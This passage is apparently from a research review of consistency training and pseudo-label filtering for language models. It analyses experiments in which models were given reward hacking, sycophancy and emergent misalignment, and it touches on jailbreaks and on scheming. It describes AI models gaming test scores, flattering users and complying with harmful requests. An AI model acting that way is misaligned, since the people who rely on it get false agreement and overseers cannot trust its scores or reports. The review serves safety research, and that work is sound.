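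| Fault | Training data | Test | Average rate before consistency training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | About 1,000 examples of gaming a task's scoring | 24 tasks, such as choosing a grader | 76% |
| Emergent misalignment | 3,000 examples of risky financial advice | 56 open questions, such as what the model would do as ruler of the world | 18% |
| Spurious correlation | Restaurant reviews where "ambiance" always goes with a good rating | Reviews that break the pattern | 40% |
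| Sycophancy | About 20 divisor problems where the user is right and the model confirms it | Problems where the user is wrong | 78% |

Reward hacking means getting a high score without doing the task as intended, for example by writing code that handles only the test cases. Emergent misalignment is broad misbehaviour that appears after training on one narrow kind of bad example. In the sycophancy data, the user was right every time, so the data contained no flattery, but the models learned to confirm whatever the user proposed.

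These faults are artificial, and a fault that a model picked up from 20 examples may be easier to remove or strengthen than one that developed in ordinary training. Africa and Mani also excluded runs where the first phase failed to induce a fault.

### The seven methods

| Method | What it does | Does it select or filter? |
|---|---|---|
| Self-Confidence | Samples three responses and keeps the one with the highest average log-probability | Selects a response |
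| Diverse-Decoding | Writes three responses with different decoding procedures, and an outside ranking model picks one | Selects a response |
| Multi-View | Takes the greedy response and drops it unless it matches a version with reasoning or one in a structured format | Filters prompts |
| Self-Refinement | Writes a draft and then an improved version | No |
| Self-Rewarding | Writes one response, scores it from 0 to 5, and puts the score in front | No |
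| Bias-augmented consistency training (BCT) | Trains the model to respond to a prompt with a misleading cue as it would without the cue | No |
| Activation consistency training (ACT) | Does the same with the network's internal activations | No |

None of these methods samples the same prompt repeatedly and counts how often each answer appears. Multi-View is the closest to a consistency filter, but it compares answers across three formats instead of repeated samples, and it uses another model, GPT-4o-mini, to judge whether they match. Self-Rewarding usually involves choosing among several responses, but in this experiment the model generated only one per prompt, so no selection took place.

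### When the best-scoring response is worse than a random one

Suppose a method draws $k$ independent responses and keeps the one with the highest score, and let $\eta(s)$ be the probability that a response with score $s$ is misconduct. Africa and Mani prove that if $\eta$ never falls as the score rises, the kept response is at least as likely to be misconduct as a single random sample, and a larger $k$ never lowers the risk. If $\eta$ falls as the score rises, selection lowers the risk instead.

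The proof starts from the fact that the highest of $k$ scores is at most $t$ only if all of them are:

$$P(S_{\max} \le t) = F(t)^k \le F(t)$$

where $F(t)$ is the probability that one score is at most $t$. Taking the maximum therefore shifts the score upward. The losing samples affect which response wins, but they reveal nothing more about the winner's conduct once its score is known. A winner with score $s$ is therefore misconduct with probability $\eta(s)$, like any other response with that score. Its overall risk is the average of $\eta$ over a higher set of scores, which is higher if $\eta$ rises and lower if it falls.

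Suppose half of a model's responses score high and half score low, and 40% of the high scorers and 20% of the low scorers are misconduct. A random response is misconduct 30% of the time. With three samples, at least one scores high with probability $1-0.5^3 = 0.875$, so the risk for the selected response is

$$0.875 \times 0.4 + 0.125 \times 0.2 = 0.375$$

More samples push the risk towards 0.40 but never past it. If the two rates were swapped, choosing from three samples would lower the risk to 0.225.

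A consistency filter that drops whole prompts needs a different formula, because it chooses between prompts and not between responses to the same prompt. If $M$ means that a pseudo-label is misconduct, Bayes' rule gives

$$P(M \mid \text{kept}) = P(M)\,\frac{P(\text{kept} \mid M)}{P(\text{kept})}$$

Suppose a model flatters the user on 60 of 100 prompts and answers honestly on the other 40. If the filter keeps 90% of the flattering responses and 60% of the honest ones, 54 flattering and 24 honest responses remain, so the share of flattery in the training data rises from 60% to 69%. The share of misbehaviour rises whenever the model is more consistent when it misbehaves than when it behaves well.

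### What happened to the four faults

The paper's main text counts 602 runs, but its appendix tables add up to 682. BCT and ACT had 80 runs each, and the main text counts 80 for the two together. Some plotted percentages also differ from the appendix totals because the plots leave out the 70B models. The appendix tables give these results:

| Fault | Runs where it fell, all methods | Runs where it fell, without BCT and ACT |
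|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | 111 of 175 (63%) | 72 of 135 (53%) |
| Emergent misalignment | 115 of 160 (72%) | 77 of 120 (64%) |
| Spurious correlation | 86 of 173 (50%) | 66 of 133 (50%) |
| Sycophancy | 43 of 174 (25%) | 34 of 134 (25%) |

The right-hand column is more relevant to filters because it covers only the methods that produce pseudo-labels. Reward hacking fell in about half of those runs. The 75% of runs where sycophancy did not fall include any runs where it stayed the same, so it did not necessarily rise in them.

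Another reason to set BCT and ACT aside is that models trained with them averaged 0.26 and 0.28 on MMLU, a four-option test where guessing gives 0.25. A model that can barely answer questions is also bad at gaming tests, which could explain why reward hacking fell in 39 of these 40 runs. The other methods may have damaged the models too, because the appendix gives conflicting MMLU scores for them. One table gives each method an average of about 0.52, while another, which groups the label-generation runs by model, gives averages between 0.25 and 0.42.

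Africa and Mani also ran two comparisons on four of the smaller models. One, the greedy control, trains on one greedy response per prompt, with no scoring, selection or filtering. The other uses an outside reward model to pick the best of several responses. The table shows the average change in each fault for the smaller models, in percentage points.

| Method | Reward hacking | Emergent misalignment | Spurious correlation | Sycophancy |
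|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy control | −7.1 | −0.8 | +1.2 | −0.7 |
| Self-Confidence | −2.8 | 0.0 | +2.2 | +4.2 |
| Diverse-Decoding | −27.7 | +0.2 | −3.9 | −1.7 |
| Multi-View | −2.0 | −1.4 | +2.5 | +4.2 |
| Self-Refinement | −11.6 | −5.3 | +0.1 | +7.8 |
| Self-Rewarding | −1.5 | −1.9 | −2.7 | +6.0 |
| Outside reward model | −6.2 | −0.5 | +1.7 | +1.5 |
| BCT | −48.5 | −17.5 | −13.2 | +10.0 |
| ACT | −55.2 | −17.2 | +9.5 | +18.8 |

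Picking responses with an outside reward model did not prevent the problem. Sycophancy fell in only 2 of those 20 runs, though the average rise was small.

The emergent misalignment result depends partly on where one draws the line. GPT-4o rated each response from 0 to 100, and a rating below 30 counted as misaligned. When Africa and Mani moved the cutoff in a subset of 75 runs, the average fall was 1.6 points with a cutoff of 20 and 6.7 points with a cutoff of 40. Consistency training therefore removed mostly borderline responses and left most of the severe ones. (In this subset, the fault fell in at least 96% of runs at every cutoff, which is hard to square with 61% of the smaller models' runs in the main analysis.)

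### One model accounts for most of the rise in sycophancy

Across the five methods that produce pseudo-labels, sycophancy rose by an average of 19.8 points in the base version of Llama-3.1-8B but fell by 0.2 points in the instruction-tuned version, which had been trained to act as an assistant. Africa and Mani conclude that learning from human feedback protects a model from this rise in sycophancy, though the comparison in the appendix covers only one pair of models.

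The rise in sycophancy was concentrated in base Llama. The average rise across all five smaller models was 4.1 points, but if each model counted equally in that average, the other four rose by only about 0.2 points on average. Sycophancy fell in just 24% of the smaller models' runs, so many runs probably showed little or no change. Some models may have agreed with nearly every wrong answer before consistency training, which would leave little room for a rise.

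The paper's significance tests treat every run as independent, and for sycophancy they give p-values below one in a billion. But runs on the same model are likely to behave alike, so the evidence is weaker than those p-values suggest. It supports the claim that these methods rarely fixed sycophancy and made it much worse in one base model.

The 70B results are even less certain, because the ten runs for each fault came from only two faulty models, each trained with five methods. Reward hacking rose in all ten runs, by an average of 23.0 points, the opposite of the result in smaller models. Emergent misalignment fell in all ten and spurious correlation in nine. Sycophancy fell in four but rose by 8.2 points on average. A developer who tests a filter on a small model could therefore be wrong about whether it will increase or reduce a fault in a large one.

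Models also complied more with harmful requests after consistency training. StrongREJECT scores this compliance from 0 to 1, where lower is safer. The average score rose from 0.003 to 0.113, with an increase in 489 of 494 runs. One passage in the appendix mistakenly treats a higher score as safer and calls the rise an improvement. The increase tended to be slightly larger in runs where the induced fault fell most. The starting score may have been so low because the narrowly trained models gave useless answers. There are also no StrongREJECT scores for the greedy control, so any further fine-tuning could have caused the rise.

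### What explains the changes?

If selection caused these effects, the scores should predict misconduct, but they barely did. In most of the conditions that Africa and Mani examined, the misconduct rate varied by less than 10 points across ten groups of responses ranked by score. For a 70B model that hacked rewards, it ranged from 47% to 56%. Picking the highest-scoring response can't shift the labels further than that, which is far too little to explain Diverse-Decoding's 27.7-point reduction in reward hacking. (The theorem does not strictly cover Diverse-Decoding anyway, because its three candidates come from different procedures.)

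They then varied the number of samples from 1 to 16, using Llama-3.1-8B with reward hacking. With one sample there is nothing to select, yet reward hacking still fell by 15% to 22%, depending on the method, and more samples did not reliably help. These must be relative changes, because the appendix gives a starting rate of 22.78% for this test, and the rate fell by 39% in a related test with the same starting rate, which would be impossible in percentage points. A rate of 22.78% would match 41 cases in 180, so a fall of 22% would mean nine fewer cases. With numbers that small, many of the differences between sample sizes could be noise.

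The greedy control is better evidence. It selected nothing, yet it reduced reward hacking more than three of the five pseudo-label methods did. But it did not raise average sycophancy, while four of the five methods raised it by 4 to 8 points.

The most informative comparison for a consistency filter is between Multi-View and the greedy control, because both train on greedy responses and only Multi-View filters them. On the same models and seeds, sycophancy was 7.2 points higher with the filter (p = 0.042). This would be expected if the models were more consistent when they flattered the user. However, no other method's sycophancy result differed significantly from the control's, and this difference would not be significant after correcting for the number of methods tested. Base Llama may account for much of the difference, and the smaller training set left after filtering may also contribute.

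Africa and Mani propose that the main cause is distribution shift, meaning that the pseudo-labels as a whole differ from the model's ordinary outputs. They define it as

$$\Delta_{\text{dist}} = \mathbb{E}_{x}\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(Q(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,P(\cdot \mid x)\big)\big]$$

where $P$ is the faulty model's output distribution and $Q$ is the distribution of pseudo-labels. Their best evidence is a test in which they replaced some of the pseudo-labels. When half the labels came from the original Llama-3.1-8B (the base version according to the appendix, the instruction-tuned one according to the main text), the relative fall in reward hacking grew from 19.5% to 39.0%. When half came from the stronger Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, it shrank from 24.9% to 2.4%. The source of the labels clearly mattered, and a stronger source was not better. The two starting figures also show how noisy these results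 are, since both describe training with no labels replaced.

Distribution shift only partly explains the falls in reward hacking. If the pseudo-labels were random samples at the model's ordinary temperature, $Q$ would equal $P$ and the shift would be zero. Training on them would also have no effect on average at the first step, because $\mathbb{E}_{y\sim P}[\nabla \log P(y \mid x)] = 0$. The shift must therefore come from some other property of the labels. Possible causes are greedy decoding and low temperatures, which both favour the model's most probable outputs, the 256-token limit on every response, and the score that Self-Rewarding adds to each label. The experiments do not separate these causes, and Africa and Mani acknowledge that they lack a complete causal account.

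The explanation fits the sycophancy results less well. The greedy control also trains on self-generated labels, so if self-training alone raised sycophancy, the control should have raised it too. The paper attributes the difference to selection and scoring, but Self-Refinement and Self-Rewarding, which select nothing, produced the largest rises of the five methods, and Diverse-Decoding, which does select, produced a small fall. Temperature does not explain the difference either, since Multi-View uses greedy responses like the control. Each method probably shifts the labels in its own direction, but that does not predict which methods will do harm.

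A broader hypothesis in the paper is that consistency training strengthens stable faults and weakens brittle ones. The sycophantic responses followed a rigid template of validation and praise, while the reward hacks took many forms. The KL divergence between labels from an 8B and a 70B instruction-tuned model was about ten times as large for reward hacking as for sycophancy. However, this compares two models and does not show how often either one repeats itself. A direct test would be to resample each faulty model on the same prompts and check whether its more consistent faults grew more under consistency training.

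Africa and Mani expect scheming, in which a model hides its aims while appearing to cooperate, to be coherent and goal-directed. If so, the hypothesis implies that consistency training would strengthen it, but they did not test this.

### Taking the target from a cleaner prompt

If most of a model's samples agree with a user who thinks the greatest common divisor of 48 and 18 is 8, training on consistency-filtered samples can teach the model to agree too. BCT instead samples the model's answer to a prompt that omits the user's guess. If the model answers 6, BCT trains it to give that response even when the user proposes 8.

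Chua, Rees and colleagues (2024) introduced this method in *Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought* and tested it on GPT-3.5-Turbo. They collected the model's reasoning on ordinary multiple-choice questions, added a user's suggested answer to each question, and fine-tuned the model to give its original reasoning anyway. They chose the suggested answer at random, so it was sometimes right. This kept the model from learning that the user is always wrong.

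The outcome measure was how much more often a model picked a particular wrong answer when the prompt included a suggestion favouring it. The self-training control received the same amount of training, but on the model's own responses to questions without such suggestions.

| Source of bias | Before | Self-training control | BCT |
|---|---|---|---|
| User suggests an answer | 23% | 16% | 3% |
| User asks "Are you sure?" | 50% | 39% | 17% |
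| Prompt contains an argument for a wrong answer | 67% | 72% | 59% |
| Order of two responses | 51% | 48% | 49% |
| Average of the eight biases not used in training | 43% | 38% | 27% |

BCT nearly eliminated the bias it trained on and partly reduced other biases. It barely changed the effect of response order. Chua and colleagues point out that BCT needs a prompt without the bias, which isn't possible here because two responses always appear in some order. BCT also didn't make the model's answers more consistent across paraphrases of a question. On tasks that require repeating a user's mistake, accuracy fell from 52.4% to 45.0%, so the model had become somewhat too ready to ignore the user.

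*Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (Irpan, Turner and colleagues, 2025) tested BCT on newer models and introduced ACT. The table shows how often each model avoided a wrong answer the user had suggested.

| Model | Before | BCT | ACT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 48.9% | 61.7% | 64.0% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 70.4% | 80.0% | 82.4% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 62.1% | 74.0% | 73.3% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 67.8% | 79.5% | 80.1% |
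| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.0% | 89.2% | 86.7% |

All four Gemma models improved by about 10 points or more. Gemini 2.5 Flash, which started out the least sycophantic, improved by 3 points with BCT and hardly at all with ACT. General knowledge scores stayed about the same or rose slightly in most cases.

They also turned the responses into preference pairs, with the response to the clean prompt as chosen and the response to the prompt containing the user's suggestion as rejected. DPO on these pairs helped the Gemma models but reduced Gemini's score from 86.0% to 73.0%. Taking the preferred responses from clean prompts therefore does not guarantee a good result with every training method.

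Jailbreaks are prompts that trick a model into answering dangerous requests. For training against them, Irpan and colleagues kept only requests that the model refused when asked plainly but answered when jailbroken, because a model that misbehaves on the plain request would learn to be unsafe more consistently. BCT with this filter cut the success rate of one set of attacks on Gemini from 67.8% to 2.9%, but on one test of harmless requests that look dangerous, the share that Gemini answered fell from 98.1% to 73.1%.

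Africa and Mani use the same point to explain why BCT and ACT raised sycophancy in their experiments. They say the earlier models usually behaved well on clean prompts, whereas theirs were already sycophantic, so their responses to clean prompts were often sycophantic too. This doesn't fully explain the result, because the clean prompt in the paper's example only asks for the greatest common divisor of 56 and 21. The model may get the answer wrong, but the prompt contains no opinion to agree with. The damage to the models' general abilities may explain more, since a model that can no longer work out a divisor cannot correct the user. Africa and Mani's explanation applies better to a consistency filter, which samples responses with the user's opinion still in the prompt.

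In *two more methods for consistency training and some new ways*, a follow-up that Africa supervised, Gautam, Shah and colleagues used consistency training to repair models that misbehaved only in some contexts. The models had learned harmful behaviour under a special system prompt, so they behaved well without it. The harmful behaviour could return when that prompt, or a paraphrase of it, appeared. Training the models to respond to the special prompt as they did without it cut misbehaviour to near zero. Even a model with a serious fault can therefore supply good training targets if its developers know in which contexts it behaves well.

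Training targets that are good for one situation can be bad for another. Gautam and colleagues trained a Gemma model to stay calm and engaged after repeated rejection, and it became worse at refusing jailbreaks. They suggest that it had learned to keep engaging, which is the wrong response to a dangerous request.

It is less clear what to do when nobody knows of a context where the model behaves well. The UK AI Security Institute's research agenda, *Methods for Post-training and Elicitation*, lists as an open problem whether methods such as Internal Coherence Maximization could train away a model's initial misalignment.

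### Letting each model curate the next one's data

Young (2025), in *If It's Nice, Do It Twice*, proposes applying a related idea to pretraining, the stage at which a model learns from a large body of text. A model trained on the raw corpus scores every document against a written constitution, and the developer removes those that score as too harmful. A new model trains on the remaining documents and filters them again, and so on:

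$$C_{n+1} = \{\,d \in C_n : \text{score}(M_n, d) < \tau\,\}$$

Here $C_n$ is the corpus in round $n$, $M_n$ is the model trained on it, and $\tau$ is the threshold for removal. The scores come from the model's judgement of each document, not from resampling. Consistency here means that, at the end point, a model trained on the corpus would remove nothing from it.

Young proves that the process must stop, because each round can only remove documents and the corpus is finite. The proof assumes nothing about the curator, so it also holds for a bad one. If the first model classifies flattery as kindness, it will keep the flattering documents, and the next model will learn from them. An empty corpus also meets the definition of consistency, because it contains no documents to reject. Young acknowledges that the guarantee covers self-consistency, not agreement with human values.

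Repeating the process corrects chance misses, much as resampling does, but not errors that the models share. The argument for repetition is that if each round removes a fraction $p$ of the remaining harmful documents, only $(1-p)^n$ of them are left after $n$ rounds. This assumes that each curator finds the same share of what earlier curators missed. Suppose the first model recognises 80% of harmful documents as harmful and catches each of those with probability 0.9, but approves of the other 20%. One round leaves 28% of the harmful documents. By the formula, a second round would leave $0.28^2$, or about 8%. If later models approve of the same 20%, however, the second round leaves about 21%, and no number of further rounds will bring the figure below 20%.

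The proposal therefore depends on each new model detecting something that the previous one missed. Young argues that a model trained on cleaner text may detect harmful documents more easily, but concedes that it might instead lose the ability to recognise them. The paper reports no experiments.

The paper's strongest practical argument is that people can read a corpus but cannot yet read a network's parameters. They could check a random sample of the final documents, and look closely at any that one model accepted and the next rejected. Young also suggests lowering the weight of doubtful documents instead of deleting them. That would reduce the effect of wrongly rejecting a useful document, an error that a check of the final corpus alone would miss. The paper's limit on how much useful material curation can remove cannot hold for every corpus, though the paper states that it does, because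 deleting every document would remove all the useful material along with the harmful material.

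## Which rare but important cases does the filter drop?

A consistency filter removes cases that the model handles unreliably, and in alignment data these can include rare situations where a mistake would be serious. Suppose a developer has 10,000 good demonstrations. Of these, 9,900 cover everyday requests, and the model reproduces each in 90% of its samples. The other 100 cover a rare hazard, such as a question about painkillers that hints at an overdose, and the model reproduces each in 50% of its samples. The developer keeps a demonstration if at least 8 of 10 samples match it.

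| | Before | Chance of passing | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday requests | 9,900 | 93% | about 9,205 |
| Rare hazard | 100 | 5.5% | 5 or 6 |
| Hazard's share of the data | 1% | | 0.06% |

The filter keeps 92.1% of the data overall but drops nearly all the hazard demonstrations. If these had passed as often as the rest, it would have kept 93.0%, so their loss lowers the overall figure by less than one point.

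If the filter keeps a fraction $k_r$ of the rare examples and $k_c$ of the common ones, the rare share changes from $\rho$ to $\rho'$ according to

$$\frac{\rho'}{1-\rho'} = \frac{k_r}{k_c}\cdot\frac{\rho}{1-\rho}$$

Here $k_r/k_c$ is 0.055/0.93, or 0.059, so the odds fall about 17-fold. This factor doesn't depend on how rare the hazard is, but the developer would notice the loss if the hazard made up 30% of the data.

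The five or six hazard demonstrations that pass the filter do so by luck. They are no better than the ones it drops, since the model reproduces all 100 at the same rate. With 40 samples and the same 80% cutoff, fewer than one in a thousand would pass, so measuring consistency more precisely makes the loss worse. Lowering the cutoff to at least 6 in 10 keeps 38% of the hazard demonstrations, but their share of the data still falls to 0.38%. Hazard demonstrations may also be among the most useful examples to train on, as the MaybeKnown facts were for PaLM 2.

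### Hard questions go first

Filters that use an answer key also lose difficult cases. In *DART-Math*, Tong, Zhang and colleagues (2024) examined part of MetaMathQA, a popular training set. That part was built by rejection sampling on the MATH training questions, keeping only solutions that matched the reference answers. Level 5, the hardest of MATH's five levels, had the most training questions, but 51.1% of them were missing from the filtered data because no attempt at them had succeeded. Level 5 questions supplied only 10.5% of the solutions kept.

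The 8-of-10 rule is much stricter than rejection sampling, which keeps a question if any attempt succeeds. If the model solves a question half the time, rejection sampling with ten attempts drops it about 0.1% of the time, while the 8-of-10 rule drops it about 95% of the time.

Many of the missing questions were probably solvable. With enough attempts, DeepSeekMath models found the right answer at least once for more than 99% of 500 MATH test questions. But the questions and models were different, and a right answer can follow from faulty reasoning, so this result doesn't show how many of the missing questions more sampling would recover.

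Tong and colleagues addressed this by sampling more attempts at harder questions. They measured a question's difficulty by its fail rate, the share of attempts that miss the reference answer. The fail rate is one minus the question's consistency score against that answer, so a question with a low score gets more data instead of being dropped. For one dataset, they aimed for 40 correct solutions to every question. For the other, they set the number in proportion to the fail rate, with up to 192 solutions for the hardest questions and at least one for the easiest. They compared both with ordinary rejection sampling, using datasets of about 590,000 examples each. The table shows average accuracy on six mathematics tests.

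| Base model | Equal attempts per question | Equal solutions per question | More solutions for harder questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 34.3% | 37.4% | 38.8% |
| Llama3-8B | 35.2% | 38.7% | 39.7% |
| DeepSeekMath-7B | 48.3% | 49.2% | 49.4% |
| Llama3-70B | 48.5% | 49.1% | 49.3% |

The two weaker models gained most, and the largest gains were mostly on the harder tests. Favouring hard questions lowered scores on GSM8K, the easiest test, by 0.6 to 1.4 points.

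Keeping a few hard cases may not be enough. When Tong and colleagues added one correct solution to the ordinary dataset for each question it lacked, accuracy on MATH barely improved. The model might likewise learn very little from the few hazard demonstrations that pass the 8-of-10 rule.

Recovering the hard questions took about 150 million attempts and 160 days of computing on one A100 chip. A developer who has already paid for human-written demonstrations of a rare hazard only has to avoid deleting them.

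### Losses over several rounds

Repeating the process can compound the loss. In *Mitigating Tail Narrowing in LLM Self-Improvement via Socratic-Guided Sampling*, Ding, Xi and colleagues (2024) ran several rounds of rejection sampling and training, again checking samples against reference answers. They illustrate the effect with a normal distribution whose variance shrinks by a factor $\lambda$ when the model samples from it. This removes unusual cases first and leaves the mean unchanged. If $\lambda = 0.8$ and each round samples from the result of the last, cases more than two of the original standard deviations from the mean fall from 4.6% of the data to 2.5% after one round and 0.18% after four.

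In the experiments, most of the gain came in the first round of self-training, and progress stopped after the third. With only one or two attempts per question, three of the four models did worse than after training on the original human solutions. Adding a reference solution for every question the model had failed to solve raised accuracy at each sampling level.

The models' self-generated data had fewer hard problems, shorter solutions, and more predictable wording than the original data. Ding and colleagues say this narrowing gets worse with each round, but their comparison of self-generated data with the original data shows only that the narrowing exists.

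Their remedy is to help the model with any question it solves less than half the time. The table shows results for Llama3-8B after four rounds, with accuracy averaged over the three datasets used in training.

| How the model retries hard questions | Total attempts | Questions solved | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No retries | 0.24 million | 68.6% | 36.9% |
| Up to 64 unaided attempts | 0.85 million | 86.4% | 38.2% |
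| Up to 128 unaided attempts | 1.26 million | 88.7% | 37.6% |
| With the answer | 0.31 million | 98.5% | 38.7% |
| With the full solution | 0.29 million | 99.8% | 39.1% |
| With a larger model's feedback | 0.31 million | 97.3% | 39.3% |
| With the first steps of the solution | 0.32 million | 90.2% | 41.6% |

Giving the model help recovered more questions than letting it retry unaided, and took a fraction of the attempts. But of the four methods, the one that recovered the fewest questions gave the best accuracy. Models that saw the full solution tended to skip steps when they wrote their own, which may explain part of the difference. So a solution to a hard question that a model reached with a hint isn't necessarily a good training example.

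### Thresholds for rare classes

Researchers who train classifiers on pseudo-labels have long dealt with class imbalance, where some categories have far more examples than others, and they distinguish precision from recall. Precision is the share of a class's labels that are correct, and recall is the share of its true members that receive the label. If 100 prompts are hazardous and a model labels 40 prompts as hazardous, 36 of them correctly, its precision is 90% and its recall is 36%.

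A classifier trained on imbalanced data predicts the common classes too often. Its pseudo-labels inherit the bias, and training on them makes it worse. One response is to set a separate confidence threshold for each class. FlexMatch, a well-known method, lowers the threshold for classes on which the classifier is less confident. Li, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Imbalanced Semi-Supervised Learning via Label Refinement and Threshold Adjustment*, argue that this tracks recall when it should track precision. If $\hat y$ is the pseudo-label and $y$ the true class, the accuracy of a set of pseudo-labels is

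$$P(\hat y = y) = \sum_c P(y = c \mid \hat y = c)\,P(\hat y = c)$$

where the first factor is the precision for class $c$. They look for the thresholds that give the most correct labels when the total number of labels is fixed, and conclude that every class should have the same precision. Strictly, their derivation requires the last examples admitted to each class to be equally likely to be right. Equal precision follows only if accuracy changes little as the threshold moves. They estimate the precision from labelled examples held out of training.

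The objective gives a correct label for a rare hazard no more weight than any other correct label. A developer who thinks the hazard matters more would have to add the extra weight separately.

Lowering the threshold for rare classes can let in wrong labels. *Gradient-based Sampling for Class Imbalanced Semi-supervised Object Detection* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2024) describes two opposite errors in object detection, where a model finds and names things in images. A biased detector mistakes rare objects for common ones or for background. Methods that favour rare classes can make it mistake common objects or background for rare objects. Since a rare class has few genuine examples, those wrong labels can dominate what the detector learns about it. For a consistency filter, a lower threshold is fairly safe for hazard demonstrations that experts wrote, but riskier for pseudo-labels, which a model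 generates.

### When filtering makes a group's labels less accurate

The filter can also leave a group with worse labels than it had before. *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (Jones, Sagawa et al., 2020) studies classifiers that abstain when their confidence is below a threshold. A pseudo-label filter does much the same when it drops prompts with low consistency scores.

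The experiments used five image and text datasets in which a misleading feature usually goes with the right label. In one, the task was to find fluid around the lungs in chest X-rays. Doctors usually treat the fluid with a chest tube, so a model can learn to look for tubes and miss patients who have fluid but no tube. Those patients matter most because some may not have been diagnosed or treated yet.

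Abstaining raised average accuracy on all five datasets, but it didn't consistently help the group with the lowest initial accuracy. On a dataset of celebrity photos, that group's accuracy fell steadily as the model abstained more. On three others, including the X-rays, it rose at some thresholds and fell at others. On the fifth, a test of whether one sentence implies another, it rose from 65% to 75% when the model answered only half the questions, while the next-worst group's accuracy rose from 77% to 95%.

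Jones and colleagues explain this with the margin, which equals the model's confidence when it is right and minus its confidence when it is wrong. At threshold $\tau$ the model answers only if its margin is at least $\tau$ or at most $-\tau$. If $F$ is the cumulative distribution of a group's margins, the accuracy of the remaining answers is

$$A(\tau) = \frac{1-F(\tau)}{1-F(\tau)+F(-\tau)}$$

They prove a simple rule for distributions that, like the normal distribution, are symmetric and "left-log-concave", meaning that $\log F$ is concave for values up to the mean. Raising the threshold increases a group's accuracy if it starts at 50% or more and lowers it otherwise. The table applies the rule to three groups whose margins are normal with a standard deviation of 1, at a threshold of 1.

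| Accuracy before filtering | Share of answers kept | Accuracy of the kept answers |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 62% | 98% |
| 60% | 33% | 68% |
| 40% | 33% | 32% |

The filter removes more answers from the group that started at 40%, and the remaining ones are less accurate. Real groups don't always meet the conditions. In the X-ray data, for example, the worst group started above 50% but had a long tail of confident errors, and its accuracy rose and then fell.

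For a consistency filter, accuracy means the share of majority answers that are right. Suppose a model is mostly right on ordinary questions but agrees with the user on most prompts where the user states a false belief. Accuracy on the false-belief prompts is below 50% before filtering, so filtering may well raise the share of sycophantic labels among them while raising overall accuracy.

The experiments used classifiers rather than chat models and measured confidence mainly by predicted probability. The results were similar with Monte Carlo dropout, which repeats a prediction with random parts of the network switched off and so is closer to resampling.

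The paper's remedy is to reduce the gap before filtering. Jones and colleagues used a training method that minimises the loss of the worst-off group instead of the average loss, and found that abstaining then improved accuracy in every group. But the method needs to know which group each training example belongs to, and a developer may not have thought to label the hazard whose examples the filter would drop.

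### Disagreement among people

All of this assumes that each example has one right answer. Where people's judgements differ, an agreement filter can also remove information about how they differ. In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tested this by having 1,095 people in the United States and Germany rate model responses to prompts about gender. About three people rated each of 1,761 prompt–response pairs on five-point scales, and their ratings differed in 85.3% of cases.

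Ali and colleagues used the toxicity ratings to build five training sets, each handling disagreement differently. They used DPO to train seven models with 1 to 14 billion parameters on each set. GPT-4o-mini then scored the models' responses for toxicity from 0 to 1. The table shows the average change in score after DPO.

| How the training set handles disagreement | Change in toxicity |
|---|---|
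| Keeps every rating | −0.242 |
| Averages the ratings for each pair | −0.229 |
| Takes the majority rating, breaking ties at random | −0.158 |
| Takes the first rater's rating | −0.146 |
| Keeps only pairs with unanimous ratings | −0.039 |

The unanimous set did worst, but the comparison did not control for the amount of data. If toxicity ratings differed about as often as ratings overall, only about 260 of the 1,761 pairs had unanimous toxicity ratings. The paper does not give the size of each set, so the poor result could come from too little data, the loss of contested cases, or both.

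Averaging and majority voting make a fairer comparison because both produce one label per pair. Averaging did clearly better and nearly matched keeping every rating. This suggests the benefit came from how strongly people objected, not just from having more labels. The voting rule was also weak in this setting. If three people answer "disagree", "neutral" and "strongly agree", there is no majority, so the rule picks one of the three at random, while the average rounds to neutral. That may be why majority voting barely beat taking the first rating.

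*Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* looks more closely at what a majority vote removes. Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026) used DICES, a dataset in which 123 people each judged the safety of a chatbot's responses in 350 conversations. They described each conversation with a list of concepts, such as "model: changing the subject", and fitted simple rules to predict when a given person or group will call a response unsafe. Comparing these rules shows where people apply different standards.

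They found three reasons for disagreement, which call for different responses:

- Some raters misread the task and marked a harmless response as unsafe because the user's message was harmful. Clearer instructions would fix this.
- The policy was ambiguous about some cases, such as a chatbot that changes the subject without objecting to a harmful remark. Somebody has to rewrite the policy.
- Groups had different priorities. When a user argued that the Earth is flat, the chatbot replied warmly and moved on to Mount Everest. Millennial raters called this unsafe more readily than older ones did. Here people have to decide whose judgement should count.

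The researchers then compared each demographic group's rules with rules fitted to the overall majority vote. Most groups had rules that caught responses the group considered unsafe but the majority considered safe. A model trained on majority labels would not learn these objections. The researchers did not check for the reverse case, where a group considers a response acceptable but the majority does not. They also did not train a chatbot on the different labels, so the effect on its behaviour is unknown.

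Both studies involve different people, whereas a consistency filter samples one model repeatedly. The lesson applies only if the model's minority answers reflect a real feature of the case, such as a competing consideration, rather than just random error. The model must also give those answers often enough to appear in the samples. This second condition may not hold. Zhang, Milli and others, cited by Ali and colleagues, found that 21 leading models varied much less in their preferences than people in five countries did. On a contested question, then, ten matching samples may reflect only how uniform the model is, and the filter would keep the example as if everyone agreed.

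### Wrong examples and rare ones

One fair argument for filtering is that many low-consistency examples are simply wrong. Some of the hardest preference pairs that Gao and colleagues printed had plainly bad labels. Whether this justifies dropping everything below a threshold depends on what else falls below it. Suppose 300 of the everyday demonstrations in the opening example are wrong, and the model almost never reproduces them.

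| | In the data | Dropped by "8 of 10" | Dropped by "32 of 40" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound everyday demonstrations | 9,600 | 674 | 149 |
| Sound hazard demonstrations | 100 | 94 or 95 | 100 |
| Wrong demonstrations | 300 | 300 | 300 |

Wrong demonstrations make up 3% of the data but 28% of what the ten-sample rule drops, so the dropped demonstrations are a good place to look for mistakes, though most of them are sound. Taking 40 samples keeps most of the everyday demonstrations that the ten-sample rule drops, but it also drops every hazard demonstration. Wrong demonstrations then make up 55% of what is dropped.

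In this example the scores could separate the hazard demonstrations, which score around 0.5, from the wrong demonstrations, which score near 0. But demonstrations of a hazard that the model nearly always mishandles also score near 0, so the developer needs other evidence to tell them from the wrong ones.

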